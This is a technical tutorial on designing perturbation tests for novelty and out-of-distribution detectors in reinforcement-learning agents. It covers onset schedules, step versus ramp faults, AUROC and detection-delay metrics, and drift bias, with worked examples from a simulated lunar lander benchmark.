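# Abrupt and gradual changes in tests of whether an agent notices novelty

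## How a perturbation test works and what its schedule specifies

A perturbation test checks whether an alarm goes off when conditions change around a trained agent. The experimenter runs the agent in a simulator, alters its sensors, its motors or the simulated physics partway through, and records whether a separate program, the detector, raises an alarm, and how soon. The agents in these tests come from reinforcement learning, a method that trains a program by trial and error to collect reward. Training produces a policy: a rule, usually a neural network, that takes the latest observation and returns an action. A policy that does well under its training conditions can behave unpredictably outside them, and conditions do change after deployment. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, name mechanical wear, weather and the behaviour of other actors as causes. ("Out-of-distribution"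 is the field's term for data unlike the training data.)

An alarm is useful only if it triggers a response. The system might halt, hand control to a simpler and safer controller, or ask a person. For a self-driving car, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest parking at the side of the road, and Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, add the option of switching to manual control. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that a missed change lets hazardous operation continue, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns and lead operators to disregard the alerts.

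*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for simulating environments that change over time, separates the monitor that detects a change from both the agent and the component that updates the agent's model of the world. The monitor can detect changes perfectly without giving the agent any information about how to act.

### One flight of a simulated lunar lander

A common test case is a spacecraft that has to land on a pad. According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation, the craft starts at the top centre of the screen with a random push. At each step, the policy receives eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt, rate of rotation, and two on-off values for whether each leg touches the ground. It returns one of four actions: fire the main engine, the left side engine or the right side engine, or do nothing.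 The flight ends when the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) built a perturbation test around this task. They trained a policy for 210,000 steps, until it averaged about 230 points a flight (200 counts as solving the task), and then froze it so that it could not change during the test.

Next they flew it thirty times with nothing wrong. The detector learns what normal behaviour is only from these clean flights. A dynamics model, for example, learns to predict the next eight numbers from the current eight and the action. Its anomaly score at each step is the size of its prediction error, so a high score means that the craft moved in a way that could not be predicted from the clean flights. Other detectors ignore the action and score how unusual the observation is on its own.

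The detector raises an alarm at any step whose score reaches a threshold. Experimenters usually set the threshold by scoring clean flights and picking a value that few of those scores exceed. In their follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues used the 95th percentile for most detectors, calculated from clean flights held out from fitting. A model's errors tend to be smaller on the data it was fitted to, so a threshold based on those errors would set off alarms too easily on new flights.

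The perturbed flight comes next and lasts at most 500 steps. It is an ordinary flight until step 166, a third of the way in, when the perturbation begins. Other benchmarks draw the onset at random. The simulator might then multiply every step-to-step change in the craft's state by a constant factor, roughly as if the craft's mass or engine power had changed. The policy keeps flying the craft, using observations that now reflect the altered physics. The detector scores every step, and the first score after onset to reach the threshold counts as the detection.

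Mittag and colleagues ran twenty perturbed flights of a simulated lander for each type of fault, and paired each with a flight that used the same random seed but had no fault. They ran their detectors on the records after the flights had ended. An alarm in this benchmark therefore marks the step at which a deployed system could have intervened, but does not change the simulated flight.

### Changing the observations or changing the world

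Nasvytis and colleagues divide perturbations into two kinds. A sensory anomaly, such as an altimeter that reads too high, changes what the agent observes but not how the environment works. A semantic anomaly, such as stronger gravity, changes the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For practical purposes, a jammed engine is also a semantic anomaly, since the same command now produces a different result.

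The distinction determines how the experimenter has to apply the change. An experimenter can fake a sensor fault by adding noise to the readings in a recording of a clean flight, but editing a recording doesn't work for an engine fault. Suppose that in the recording the policy fires the main engine at step 200 and the craft slows down. If someone edits the recording so that the engine is off at step 200, the next row still shows the craft slowing down, because the engine fired in the real flight. Neither a healthy nor a broken lander could have produced the edited record, so a detector that raises an alarm on it has detected the edit rather than an engine fault.

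A fault applied live has different effects. The engine stays off, the craft falls faster, the policy receives the higher speed and commands more thrust, and after some steps the lander reaches positions and speeds that never occurred in the clean flights. These effects provide much of the evidence available to a detector, so Mittag and colleagues apply all their action and dynamics faults during the flight. For a stuck engine, they also log the action the policy commanded and keep the executed action out of the detector's input, as ordinary logs on a real machine might. The detector can then find the fault only through its consequences.

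Researchers use both methods for observation faults, but the two test slightly different things. Mittag and colleagues edit the recorded readings afterwards, so every detector scores an identical flight, but the policy never acted on the bad readings. Danesh and Fern corrupt the readings before the policy receives them, so the agent acts on them and its path changes too. The second method is closer to a real sensor failure, especially a gradual one, where the agent may spend a long time correcting for an error that does not exist. It can also make the agent crash quickly, which is trivial to detect, so Danesh and Fern chose faults mild enough for the policy to keep going and corrupted at most a fifth of the sensor readings.

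### The size of the perturbation over time

What remains is the schedule: when the change starts and how it develops. One formula covers the usual cases. The size of the perturbation at step t is

m(t) = M·f(t − t*)

where t* is the onset, M is the full size, and f, the profile, gives the fraction of the full size in force at each number of steps since onset. M is in whatever units suit the fault, such as degrees of sensor error or a percentage of lost thrust. Before onset f is zero. Writing u for the steps since onset, the three profiles that matter most are:

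- Step change: f(u) = 1 from u = 0 onwards.
- Ramp: f(u) = u/R until u reaches R, the length of the ramp, and 1 after that.
- Intermittent fault: f(u) = 1 while the fault is on and 0 while it is off.

In the lander benchmark, the physics fault multiplies each change in the craft's state by 1 + m(t). At a severity setting of 0.8, the full size M is 1.2, so when m(t) reaches M, the craft's state changes 2.2 times as much per step as it normally would. The table gives m(t) for that M under each profile, with a ramp of 200 steps and an intermittent fault that alternates 50 steps on and 50 off.

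| Steps since onset | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step change | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Ramp | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Intermittent fault | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Fault-detection engineers specify their test faults in much the same way. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) simulates a chemical reactor with a sensor error that grows linearly and a coolant temperature fault that jumps from 0 to 10 at 5,000 seconds and stays there. A schedule can instead specify the change at each step. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) models a drone's fault at the next sample as the current fault plus a change of limited size. For a ramp, that change is M/R at every step until the fault reaches full size. If the limit is zero,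 the fault is constant, which most fault-estimation methods assume and which fits abrupt failures better than gradual degradation.

The experimenter separately chooses the formula's onset (t*), full size (M), speed (R, for a ramp) and persistence, meaning whether f stays up, falls back to zero for good or keeps switching. Keplinger and colleagues' software has a similar separation, in which a "scheduler" determines whether a parameter changes at each step and an "update function" determines how it changes. In their worked example with a pole balanced on a cart, the pole's mass increases by 0.1 at every step, while gravity moves randomly up or down every third step. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) uses the same toolkit to apply small changes at random moments, with limits that keep gravity from falling to zero. Its changes also carry over when the simulator resets between episodes, as wear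 in a joint would, which is a further choice about persistence.

The choices are separate in the formula, but in a finite flight the onset and ramp length can limit how large the perturbation gets. With onset at step 166 of 500, a 400-step ramp reaches only about 83% of M before the flight ends. An experimenter who lengthened the ramp from 200 to 400 steps, intending to change only the speed, would also reduce the largest perturbation.

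### Scores, alarms and delays

In this invented example, a flight lasts ten steps and the perturbation starts at step 6. Before then, the perturbed flight and its clean twin are identical, so their scores are too.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 12 | 18 | 75 | 14 | 11 | 10 | 25 | 15 | 35 | 22 |
| Perturbed flight | 12 | 18 | 75 | 14 | 11 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 90 |

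AUROC measures how well the scores separate perturbed steps from normal ones, without needing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, and 0.5 is chance. Pairing each of the five perturbed scores from step 6 onwards with each of the clean twin's five scores from the same steps gives 25 pairs. The perturbed score is higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84.

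The normal scores come from the twin because scores can drift during a healthy flight, for instance as the craft nears the ground. If the end of a flight were compared with its beginning instead, that drift would count as detection. In Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, one detector reached an AUROC of 0.81 this way on clean flights with a made-up onset.

Detection delay and false-alarm rate depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 50, the first alarm after onset comes at step 9, a delay of three steps. One of the ten clean steps (step 3) also reaches 50, so the false-alarm rate is 10%. Raising the threshold to 80 removes the false alarm and lengthens the delay to four steps. Lowering it to 28 cuts the delay to one step and doubles the false-alarm rate to 20%. The AUROC is 0.84 at all three thresholds.

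AUROC also does not depend on the order in which the scores occur. If the perturbed flight had produced the same five values in reverse, 90 first and 20 last, the AUROC would still be 0.84, but the delay at a threshold of 50 would be zero. A test of slow changes that reports only AUROC therefore omits detection delay, the quantity that slowness affects most directly. The usual labels also mark every step from onset as anomalous, even the first steps of a ramp, where the perturbation is close to zero. Over the 334 steps left after onset in the lander test, a 200-step ramp averages only about 70% of its full size, so part of any drop in AUROC from a step change to a ramp with the same M comes from that smaller average.

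False-alarm rates from different fields are not interchangeable because their definitions differ. Danesh and Fern count the fraction of normal steps that raise an alarm. In setting their threshold, Nasvytis and colleagues count the fraction of fault-free episodes that raise one. Statisticians often use one divided by the mean time to a false alarm, a definition given in *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). A rate of 5% of steps means 25 alarm steps in an average 500-step flight, enough to interrupt most flights if they do not cluster.

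A delay counted in steps means little without the sampling rate. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives the example of a 60-sample delay, which is two months for a process measured daily and one second for a sensor read 60 times a second. The test also needs a rule for scoring missed detections, because a detector that never fires has no delay to average. The lander benchmark counts a miss as 334 steps, the full time from onset to the end of the flight, so an average delay close to 334 means the detector hardly ever fired.

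## Choosing when the change starts

In the lander benchmark, every perturbed flight changes at the same step, so a missed detection counts as 334 steps. Other benchmarks start the change at the beginning of the run, at a random step, or between episodes. The timing of the change determines how long a detector has to react. It also determines whether a high score afterward is evidence of a change, because some scores rise even in runs with no change.

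### The onset rules in use

The simplest rule is to run the agent in a separate, altered environment from the first step. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) did this in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for a pole balanced on a cart, a pendulum and the video game Pong. For the cart, they multiplied or divided gravity, the masses, the pole length and the motor force by up to ten, and tested the detectors on versions in which the trained agent failed. One of their anomaly scores measures how much several copies of the agent disagree about how good each action is. With a pole four times the normal length, that score exceeded its threshold from the first few steps, while in the original environment it almost always stayed below.

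So the detector could tell two environments apart, but this doesn't show how it would behave if the environment changed during a run. An agent that starts in the altered environment never settles into its usual behaviour, and a detector that compares recent steps with earlier ones has no normal earlier steps to compare against.

Mittag and colleagues start the change a third of the way into each flight so that the flight has a substantial normal phase and a longer changed one. Danesh and Fern instead switch to the altered environment at a random step and keep it until the end. Nasvytis and colleagues do the same but keep the onset at least five steps from either end of the episode, which on average gives similar numbers of normal and changed steps. Their detector scores windows of ten steps, so after the latest onsets no window contains only changed steps.

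A change can also fall between episodes. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) uses a clone of Angry Birds in which the agent chooses where to release a bird and then has no control over the shot. Each trial has 1 to 40 normal levels followed by 40 levels with a novelty such as inverted gravity, and the delay is counted in levels.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, define a novelty as a sudden and permanent change. They moved trained agents into altered versions of Atari games, grid worlds and simulated robots. An agent may take several steps before it encounters what has changed, so they count the delay from the first step at which the novelty is observable. This works for a door that is either broken or intact. For a ramp, the experimenter would also have to decide how large a perturbation must be to count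 as observable, so it is simpler to count from t*.

| Benchmark | Onset | Time left after onset | Source of normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | First step | Whole episode | Episodes in the original environment |
| Mittag and colleagues | Step 166 of 500 | 334 steps | Clean flight with the same seed |
| Danesh and Fern | Random step | Varies | Steps before onset |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | Random step, at least 5 from either end | Varies, from about 5 steps up | Steps before onset |
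| Gamage and colleagues | After 1 to 40 normal levels | 40 levels | Levels before the change |
| Zollicoffer and colleagues | Between episodes | Whole episode | Episodes in the original environment |

### Scores that rise when nothing has changed

A useless detector whose anomaly score is the step number would get a perfect AUROC of 1.0 within a flight that changes at step 166, because every changed step scores higher than every normal step before it.

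Real detectors also drift, though less than this. When Mittag and colleagues gave clean flights a made-up onset, their Lyapunov detector, which scores how fast a flight diverges from similar stretches of normal flight, reached 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.761 to 0.865). Five others, including the dynamics-model detector and CUSUM, scored between 0.64 and 0.68. A detector based on how common each observation is in normal data got 0.376, which is below chance, because its scores tended to fall during a flight. Downward drift is also harmful because it can hide a real change.

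Comparing each faulty flight with its clean twin at the same steps lowered the Lyapunov detector's average over nine fault types from 0.901 to 0.539, so almost all of its apparent skill had come from drift. The dynamics-model detector fell from 0.935 to 0.874 and kept most of its advantage over chance. The step-number detector would drop from 1.0 to exactly 0.5, because it gives both flights identical scores.

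The benchmark also reports a cruder correction, which subtracts the AUROC on falsely labelled clean flights from the ordinary AUROC and adds 0.5. Mittag and colleagues treat it only as a diagnostic. It would make a poor main score because it can lower the result of a detector that separates normal from changed steps perfectly. If that detector's scores drifted enough on clean flights to give an AUROC of 0.8 there, its corrected score would be 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.7.

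Same-time comparison also has limits. It pools all the steps after onset before ranking them, so strong drift can still hide a small effect. Suppose a fault added ten to every score of the step-number detector. Each perturbed score would be higher than the twin's score at the same step, yet the AUROC over the 334 steps would be only about 0.53. Subtracting the twin's score at each step before ranking would expose the fault. The twin also matches the perturbed flight in time but not in situation. After a live fault, one craft may be touching down while the other is still high above the pad. Part of the measured difference therefore comes from the fault's later effects on the flight, which Mittag and colleagues include on purpose.

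Choosing the onset at random does not solve the drift problem. Within any single run the changed steps still come last, so the step-number detector still gets an AUROC of 1.0 when the AUROC is calculated run by run, as Danesh and Fern calculate it. Pooling the steps of many runs with uniformly random onsets lowers its AUROC only to 5/6, or about 0.83, because changed steps still tend to come late.

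Research on time-series data ran into the same problem. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) points out that many anomalies in widely used test data from Yahoo and NASA sit near the end of the record, so a rule that always flags the last point has an excellent chance of being right. It calls this run-to-failure bias. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) proposes the broader name "nominal-to-anomaly bias" and suggests that the bias may be inherent in the task, since systems usually work before they fail. Any perturbation that lasts until the end of the episode has this bias by construction.

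Random onsets are still useful for other reasons. With a fixed onset, the fault always begins in the same narrow part of the task. A benchmark that always changes the physics at step 166, for example, never tests a fault that begins just before touchdown. A fixed onset also lets researchers tune a detector to the time of the change, perhaps without meaning to.

A deployed machine can be compared with a reference that varies with time, even though there is no identical run without the change to compare it with. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) recorded 10,000 episodes of a fixed agent controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The variance of its reward kept changing throughout the 1,000-step episode, and rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated. Their test therefore estimates the expected reward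 at each point in the episode and the covariance between points. It then adds up the rewards with weights that account for this covariance, and raises an alarm when the sum falls below a threshold set by resampling reference episodes. About 300 reference episodes were enough for reasonable results on this task.

Some robot-failure detectors adjust the threshold in a similar way. *SAFE* (2025), a detector for robots that follow written instructions, uses a separate threshold for each step, equal to the average score of successful runs at that step plus a margin. The threshold has to change because one version of the score adds up positive numbers over the run, so it rises even when the robot is succeeding. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses the same method on the grounds that a fixed threshold ignores the natural change in scores over time. Both depend on episodes that follow roughly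 the same timetable, which a machine that runs continuously does not have.

### Runs that end before the detector can react

Some random onsets leave almost no time before the episode ends, a problem that a fixed onset avoids. Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps, like the lander's, and the onset is drawn uniformly between steps 5 and 495, using the five-step margin of Nasvytis and colleagues. A 200-step ramp then reaches full size only if it starts by step 300, which happens in 295/490 of runs, or about 60%. In about 19% of runs, the perturbation does not reach even half its full size.

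Under the same rule, a step change reaches full size in every run and stays there for 250 steps on average, while a 200-step ramp spends an average of only 89 steps at full size. Longer ramps finish less often. About 91% of 50-step ramps finish, but only 19% of 400-step ramps do. If a test with these onsets found slow changes harder to detect, part of the reason would be that some episodes ended before the ramp finished. With the fixed onset at step 166, a 200-step ramp ends at step 366 and leaves up to 134 steps at full size.

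Episodes that can end early make this worse. For example, a change randomly set to start at step 400 never takes effect in a lander flight that ends at step 300. Discarding such flights leaves a sample of unusually long ones, which may differ from ordinary flights in other ways.

Short runs also distort the average delay, and how much depends on how the experimenter records a miss. Nasvytis and colleagues record the maximum episode length, about 200 steps in their tests, even if the change began ten steps before the end. The lander benchmark records the time that was left. A third option is to average over detected runs only. The table applies all three methods to an invented detector that always fires a fixed number of steps after onset. Episodes last 200 steps, and the onset is drawn uniformly between steps 5 and 195.

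| True delay | Runs detected | Average if a miss counts as 200 | Average if a miss counts as the time left | Average over detected runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95% | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| 60 | 71% | 101 | 52 | 60 |
| 150 | 24% | 188 | 95 | 150 |

Counting a miss as the full episode length overstates every delay here, and counting it as the time left after the change makes slow detectors look much faster than they are. The last column, which averages the detected runs, looks right only because the invented detector's delay is so consistent. When delays vary from run to run and the change starts late, only the quick detections happen before the episode ends, so that average is too low.

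A detector can also do well on that average by hardly ever firing. Gamage and colleagues tested several game-playing programs, including Pig Shooter, which always aims straight at the pigs. Its detector looks for a change in how often it passes levels, and that rate seldom changes. Pig Shooter had the shortest average delay, about 5 levels, but detected the novelty correctly in only about 15% of trials. Another program, Datalab, took about 8 levels and was right in about 45% of trials. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which also averages over correctly flagged failures, warns that a detector can get a low detection time by raising alarms on very few runs, or instantly on all of them.

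Alarms before onset also need a rule. If the delay is measured from onset to the first alarm step after it, regardless of earlier alarms, a detector that is always in alarm has a delay of zero. Gamage and colleagues count a trial as correct only if no alarm precedes the change. This rule makes trials with late onsets harder to get right, because a longer normal phase gives more chances for a false alarm. If each normal level had a 2% chance of a false alarm, 98% of trials would have no false alarm after one level, but only 45% would have none after forty.

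### A procedure for setting the onset

The following procedure deals with these problems for a test that compares step changes with 200-step ramps in 500-step episodes.

1. Fix the time the detector gets after onset, and make it the same in every run. It should cover the longest ramp plus some time at full size: 200 + 100 = 300 steps, for example. An alarm after that counts as a miss, even if the episode continues.
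2. Draw the onset at random from the steps that leave this much room. The latest possible onset is then step 200. The earliest should come after the agent has recovered from its random start and the detector has filled its window, perhaps at step 50. Use the same onsets and random seeds for step changes and ramps, so that the two differ only in profile. If healthy episodes often end before step 500, spread the ramp over several episodes instead.
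3. For every perturbed run, make an unchanged run with the same seed and give it the same onset on paper. These runs supply the scores for same-time comparison. They also reveal what delay the detector achieves by chance: one that fires at random on 5% of steps will raise its first "detection" about 20 steps after any onset, real or made up.
4. Report the share of perturbed runs detected within the 300 steps, the delays in those runs, and the share of unchanged runs with an alarm in the same period. State separately how many runs had an alarm before onset. For a single typical delay, take the median over all perturbed runs and treat each miss as longer than 300 steps. As long as the detector catches more than half the runs, the median does not depend on the number assigned to a miss. With twenty runs per fault, as in the lander benchmark, one extra miss lowers the detection rate by five percentage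 points, so a small gap between step changes and ramps calls for more runs.

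## Choosing how fast the change grows and whether it lasts

After choosing the onset, the experimenter has to choose the perturbation's profile, meaning how fast it grows, where it stops growing and whether it stays. Published tests vary little in profile. In the lander benchmark, five of the nine faults start at full strength and stay there, three come and go, and only one grows.

### Profiles in the lander benchmark

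Mittag and colleagues control every fault with one number, the severity σ, which runs from 0 to 1. The table gives the rules for five of their faults, where u is the number of steps since the fault began.

| Fault | Rule after onset | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics fault, step change | Multiply each change in the craft's state by 1 + 1.5σ | 1.75 times, at once |
| Physics fault, ramp | Multiply by 1 + 1.5σ·u/200, then hold from u = 200 | 1.375 times after 100 steps, 1.75 after 200 |
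| Stuck engine | Repeat the last action with probability σ | Half of all steps |
| Sensor dropout | Set each reading to zero with probability 0.8σ | 40% of readings |
| Action-dependent physics | Multiply by 1 + 1.5σ only when the policy commands the main engine | 1.75 times, on those steps |

The step change and the ramp have the same limit, so at equal σ they are sudden and gradual versions of the same fault. Mittag and colleagues compare the step change to a new payload or different terrain, and the ramp to a joint that stiffens or loses its lubricant.

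The other three are intermittent, and their severity settings need care. For the stuck engine, σ controls how often the fault acts. In their follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues specify a separate draw at each step, so a stuck spell lasts 1/(1 − σ) steps on average, which is two steps at σ = 0.5 and five at σ = 0.8. Raising the severity makes the fault more frequent and each spell longer, so an experimenter can't tell from the results which of the two mattered. A repeated action is harmless if the policy commanded the same action anyway, so the experimenter can count the steps on which the commanded and executed actions differ.

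*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), which is about training agents rather than detecting faults, has separate settings for the probability that a sensor sticks or drops out and for how many steps the fault lasts. Detector tests would benefit from the same separation, because a detector that scores windows of ten steps may respond very differently to fifty one-step faults than to a single fifty-step fault.

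Sensor dropout is hardly intermittent at moderate severity. The lander has eight readings, but the two leg contacts are already zero in flight. At σ = 0.5, the chance that none of the other six drops out on a given step is 0.6⁶, or about 5%, so the detector receives at least one false zero on about 95% of steps. At σ = 0.1, this happens on about 39% of steps, which is more like a loose connection.

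The action-dependent fault acts whenever the policy fires the main engine, so a policy that fires more often to correct its path also triggers the fault more often. The experimenter therefore can't fix the share of faulty steps in advance and has to measure it in each run.

### Where the growth stops

A gradual change needs a limit if the test is to separate its speed from its size. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested simulated walking robots with an error in their velocity readings that grew by a fixed amount ε at every step. The error began at step 300 of 1,000 and never levelled off, so by the end it was about 700 times ε. Across the sixteen values of ε, from 0.0001 to 0.5, the final error ranged from 0.07 to 350. Faster drifts were always larger too, so the experiment can't show whether speed or size made them easier to detect.

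A change can grow at a steady or a varying rate. MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, offers linear, quadratic and exponential drift in its tool for adding synthetic anomalies to recorded data. A quadratic ramp, f(u) = (u/R)², suits damage that speeds up as it gets worse. If the ramp lasts 200 steps, the change stays below half its full size for about 141 of them, compared with 100 for a linear ramp.

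The MathWorks documentation illustrates drift with a signal that starts to rise at sample 250, peaks at 260 and then drops straight back to zero, which is a step change. A detector that first raises an alarm at sample 261 may have missed the drift and responded only to the drop. VTNSI's *Drift Fault*, a reference page on sensor faults, also defines drift by a start, an end and a slope. For a test of slow growth, it is safer to hold the perturbation at full size until the time allowed for detection runs out.

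Some changes end suddenly in practice because someone repairs a machine. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* includes a schedule in which equipment degrades from episode to episode until a repair returns it to peak performance. An experimenter who uses such a cycle has to decide beforehand whether an alarm raised at the repair counts as a false alarm.

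### Sensor faults that may not be gradual

Danesh and Fern include one fault meant to be slow, called sensor drift. They add noise to a sensor "relative to the time step in a trajectory", so the noise increases as the run goes on. This wording, which also appears in the README for their code, *Anomalous RL Environments*, fits two different profiles. If the noise grows from the onset time t*, its size is proportional to t − t* and the fault is a true ramp. If it grows from the start of the episode, its size is proportional to t, so it starts above zero when the experimenter switches it on.

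If the noise grows from the start of the episode, a random onset adds a jump. In a 500-step episode with onset at step 400, 80% of the final size would arrive at once. With onsets chosen uniformly at random, the jump would average half the final size. Danesh and Fern's detector did markedly worse on drift than on other sensor faults when it predicted one step ahead, so any jump was probably small. Comparing a run with an early onset to one with a late onset would show whether the noise grows from the start, because the first corrupted reading would then be further off in the late run.

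The published drift constants are also hard to interpret. For the lander, the constant is 0.0001, which multiplied by 500 steps gives an error of only 0.05. Yet drift reduced the agent's reward by three times as much as random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The constant may therefore be applied in some other way, for example by being added to a running total. Anyone who reuses a drift fault should record and plot the actual error at each step.

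Noise that is correlated over time can look like drift as well. Nasvytis and colleagues add noise to every reading from the start of the episode and change only its correlation at onset. Before t*, each noise value is independent of the one before. Afterwards it follows

Y(t) = φ·Y(t − 1) + e(t)

where e(t) is fresh random noise and φ, which is 0.95 in their illustration, is the share of the previous value that carries over. In another version the carry-over skips a step, so Y(t) depends on Y(t − 2). Nasvytis and colleagues compare this kind of error to dust on a camera lens, which makes a whole series of readings wrong in the same way.

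With φ = 0.95, the change has a step profile. The correlation is at full strength from t*, the typical size of the noise never grows, and the errors average out to zero in the long run. A plot of a few dozen steps can still resemble a drifting sensor, because half of any error remains after 13 or 14 steps. Good results on this change are not evidence that a detector would catch a slowly growing bias.

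If e(t) keeps its original size, a φ of 0.95 makes the total noise about 3.2 times larger, and a detector could respond to the extra noise instead of the correlation. Nasvytis and colleagues avoid this by holding the magnitude constant. With the same φ, correlated noise that starts from zero at onset takes about 23 steps to reach 90% of its final variance, which makes the change unintentionally gradual for a short time.

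### Matching a ramp to a step change

To show that slow changes are harder to detect than sudden ones, an experimenter needs to compare pairs of changes that are otherwise equal. The changes in a pair can be matched on final size, average size or the harm they do, but a pair matched on one of these usually differs on the others.

The simplest way to match sudden and gradual changes is to give them the same final size. *Tracking Drift* (2026), a study of agents that keep learning while their environment changes, does this in its simplest task, where a goal either jumps by 0.5, moves 0.5 in a straight line, or swings back and forth over a range of 0.5. The match is looser in its simulated robots. The sudden version multiplies body mass by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, which differs from normal by only 0.15 on average, while the gradual version moves through the whole range.

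Hong compared a linear drift with an error that swings around zero as ε·sin(2πu/100), without matching their sizes. None of the detectors flagged the swinging error, but it was also much smaller for the same ε. At ε = 0.01, it never exceeds 0.01, while the linear error ends near 7. To match the peak of the largest swing, 0.5, the linear error would have to grow by about 0.0007 per step, which is close to the bottom of Hong's range.

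Even with equal final sizes, a ramp is smaller than a step change for much of the run. The 70% average for the lander's 200-step ramp comes from adding the growth phase, which is equivalent to 99.5 steps at full size, to the 134 steps that follow it: (99.5 + 134)/334. For a ramp of R steps and a period of W steps after onset, with R no longer than W, the average share is

1 − (R + 1)/(2W)

A 50-step ramp averages 92% over the same 334 steps. A 400-step ramp, which doesn't finish, averages 42%.

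To make the averages equal, the experimenter can shrink the step change or enlarge the ramp. At a severity of σ = 0.8, both have a full size of 1.2, but the ramp averages 0.84. Enlarging the ramp until it averages 1.2 would require σ = 1.14, which is above the benchmark's maximum of 1. The practical choice is to shrink the step change to 0.84 by setting its severity to σ = 0.56.

This match holds only for the period used to calculate it. Over the first 100 steps, the same ramp averages 25% of its full size. The match also doesn't guarantee equal scores. Many dynamics models use the squared prediction error as the score, which gives extra weight to the large perturbations late in the ramp. The average squared size of the ramp is about 23% higher than that of the matched step change.

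Matching the step and the ramp by the harm they do is closer to what an operator cares about. The experimenter runs the frozen agent with several sizes of each, measures the reward lost relative to the clean twins, and picks a pair with the same loss. Danesh and Fern's results happen to include such a pair. The lander's average reward was 213.5 normally, 129.3 with sensor drift (a 39% loss) and 124.4 when a sensor suddenly went to zero (a 42% loss). Random noise lowered it only to 185.8, a 13% loss, so comparing drift with noise would mean comparing a harmful gradual fault with a mild sudden one.

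Nasvytis and colleagues also set noise levels by their effect on reward, choosing magnitudes that lower it by about 1%, 25% and 50%. They measure this drop after training an agent in the noise. In a test of a frozen agent, the drop should be measured on the frozen agent, because it has had no chance to adapt and will usually lose more reward.

Matching by reward takes many trial runs, and the result applies to only one policy. It also cannot match a change that does no harm yet, such as early wear in a joint, even though a warning would be most useful at that stage.

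| Basis | Step change | 200-step ramp | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal final size | 1.2 | 1.2 | The cost of slow growth, including the smaller average |
| Equal average size over 334 steps | 0.84 | 1.2 | The effect of the order in which the sizes occur |
| Equal reward loss | By trial | By trial | Whether equally harmful changes are equally easy to detect |

A step change and a ramp that reach the same final size are the natural main comparison, because they represent the same fault arriving suddenly or slowly. Adding the 0.84 step change as a control takes little extra work. If a detector's AUROC on the ramp is close to its AUROC on this smaller step change, the ramp's smaller average size explains most of the drop in AUROC from the full-size step change.

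### Which steps count as changed

Mittag and colleagues, Danesh and Fern, and Nasvytis and colleagues all use the usual labels. These suit a step change, but they penalise a detector for missing the start of a ramp, when the change is close to zero. For example, ten steps into the ramp at σ = 0.8, the lander's state changes only 1.06 times as much per step as it normally would.

Suppose a detector's scores are no better than chance while the perturbation is below 0.3, and higher than every clean score once it reaches 0.3. If the perturbation's full size is 1.2 and every step after onset is labelled anomalous, the detector's AUROC is 1.00 on a step change, 0.93 on a 200-step ramp and 0.85 on a 400-step ramp. The detector is equally sensitive in all three tests, but its AUROC falls because a longer ramp has more steps below 0.3.

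One remedy is to label a step as anomalous only when the perturbation has reached a minimum size. At a minimum of 0.3, the invented detector scores 1.00 on all three. But this also shows how an experimenter could abuse the method, since almost any detector looks good if the minimum is chosen to exclude the perturbations it misses. The experimenter should base the minimum on the task and set it before running any detector. For instance, they could apply constant perturbations of increasing size and set the minimum at the largest one that leaves the agent's reward within its normal range.

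The steps between onset and the minimum size are best left out of the AUROC, because labelling them normal would penalise a detector for flagging the change early. The detection delay can still be measured from t*, so an early alarm gets full credit.

Intermittent faults raise a similar problem. When a stuck engine starts working normally again, the lander is still off course, so a high score at that moment is correct. For faults applied during the flight, every step from the first activation should therefore count as changed. If the experimenter only edited readings in a recording, the flight itself was normal, so only the edited steps should count.

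A label can also depend on whether harm occurs. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with the usual one. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 normal episodes. They then froze the policy and ran 100 episodes in each of five altered versions of the task: a box twice as large in each dimension, a box 20 times as heavy, a sphere instead of a box, a box that started near the edge of the table, and a box that slid sideways. They defined the dangerous event as dropping the object to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

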